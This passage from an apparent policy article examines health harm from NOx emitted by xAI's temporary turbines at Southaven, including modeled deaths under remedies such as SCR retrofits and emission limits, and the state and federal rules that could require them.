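Southaven's $40 million exceeds four years of the damage across Mississippi. A city or state official who counted only local gains and harm could reasonably conclude that the project was worthwhile, but nearly half the harm falls in states that had no say and got nothing.

Even in Southaven, the benefits and the exhaust don't always reach the same people. A new police building serves the whole city, while the plume falls mostly on neighborhoods to the north. A few residents near the plant may receive money directly, because xAI has offered to buy out people who agree not to join a lawsuit over the plant's noise, according to *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* (Ireland, 2026). A buyout helps a family that wants to leave, but it does nothing for the 76,000 people in the hotspot who live in Tennessee.

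Nearly all these public gains come from the data center, not from the lack of SCR. Southaven would still have been paid for its land, and Memphis would still collect its taxes, even if every turbine had SCR. The local governments would have lost these gains only if requiring SCR had driven xAI to build elsewhere, and a company in a hurry can credibly threaten to do that. A rule that applied in every state would remove that threat.

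### What each remedy would achieve

Qiang and colleagues modeled the Southaven fleet at its June 2026 output and estimated that it would cause about 4.8 deaths a year. The table shows their results.

| Measure | Fewer deaths | Deaths per year left |
|---|---|---|
| SCR on every turbine that lacks it | 88% | 0.6 |
| Every turbine held to 2 ppm | 91% | 0.4 |
| Cleanest turbines run first | 20–34% | 3.1–3.8 |

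The figures leave out ammonia. If the 29 turbines in the cost-benefit analysis emitted 2.8 ppm of it, the extra particles formed from the ammonia would cancel about a fifth of the benefit of fitting the turbines with SCR.

Running the cleanest turbines first needs no new equipment, but Mississippi's order doesn't require it. In June the 14 units with SCR ran for only about 71% of the available hours, while units that emit at least ten times as much NOx were also running. The 34% reduction would require every turbine in use to run at full power. A data center with a fluctuating load could not safely do that without other turbines ready to take over, so the lower end of the range is more realistic.

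The state has rewarded turbines that have clean exhaust with longer stays, but not consistently. Its July order let 13 of the units with SCR stay past their first year, partly because they could meet the permanent plant's limits. In September it also let two turbines without SCR, which had arrived in August 2025, stay until May 2027. In exchange, it required two others to stop early so that total emissions would not rise. If the state granted extensions only to turbines that met the permanent plant's limits, leasing companies would have a reason to buy SCR along with the turbine, which is when it costs least.

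Reviewing all of a site's turbines together would show their combined pollution, which is easy to overlook when each turbine seems small by itself. When Mississippi considered the permit for the permanent plant, it left out the temporary turbines beside the plant because they needed no construction permit. A cap on the site's total emissions would have forced the operator to use fewer turbines or cleaner ones. With SCR on every unit, the April-to-July fleet would emit roughly 250 US tons of NOx a year instead of 2,100.

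The other measures are hard to enforce without monitoring. Monitoring need not add much to the cost, since Qiang and colleagues' estimates for SCR already include a continuous NOx monitor on each turbine. Satellites are a weaker substitute, since at Southaven it took nine months for their data to show a clear rise in NO2.

Tennessee could in theory object to Mississippi's pollution. The Clean Air Act bars a state from contributing significantly to its neighbors' failure to meet air standards, and lets the neighbors petition the EPA. But when Delaware and Maryland filed such petitions, the agency took about two years to decide. A company can install a turbine, run it for a year and remove it in less time.

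Qiang and colleagues favor an emission limit that applies to each turbine wherever it operates. This would fix both gaps in the cost-benefit calculation, because the manufacturer or owner could spread the cost of SCR over the turbine's whole life, and the limit would apply even if the host state ignored harm to its neighbors. Companies would also no longer have to choose between speed and clean exhaust at each new site, provided that factories could supply enough turbines with SCR.

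The federal rule on nonroad turbines now under review at the White House could create such a limit. If the EPA sets it at about 2 ppm, which SCR can achieve, the rule would prevent most of the deaths that a fleet like Southaven's causes. If it sets the limit near the 25 ppm that most trailer-mounted turbines already meet, owners would have no reason to add SCR. Either limit would apply to each machine, so someone would still have to review the site as a whole.
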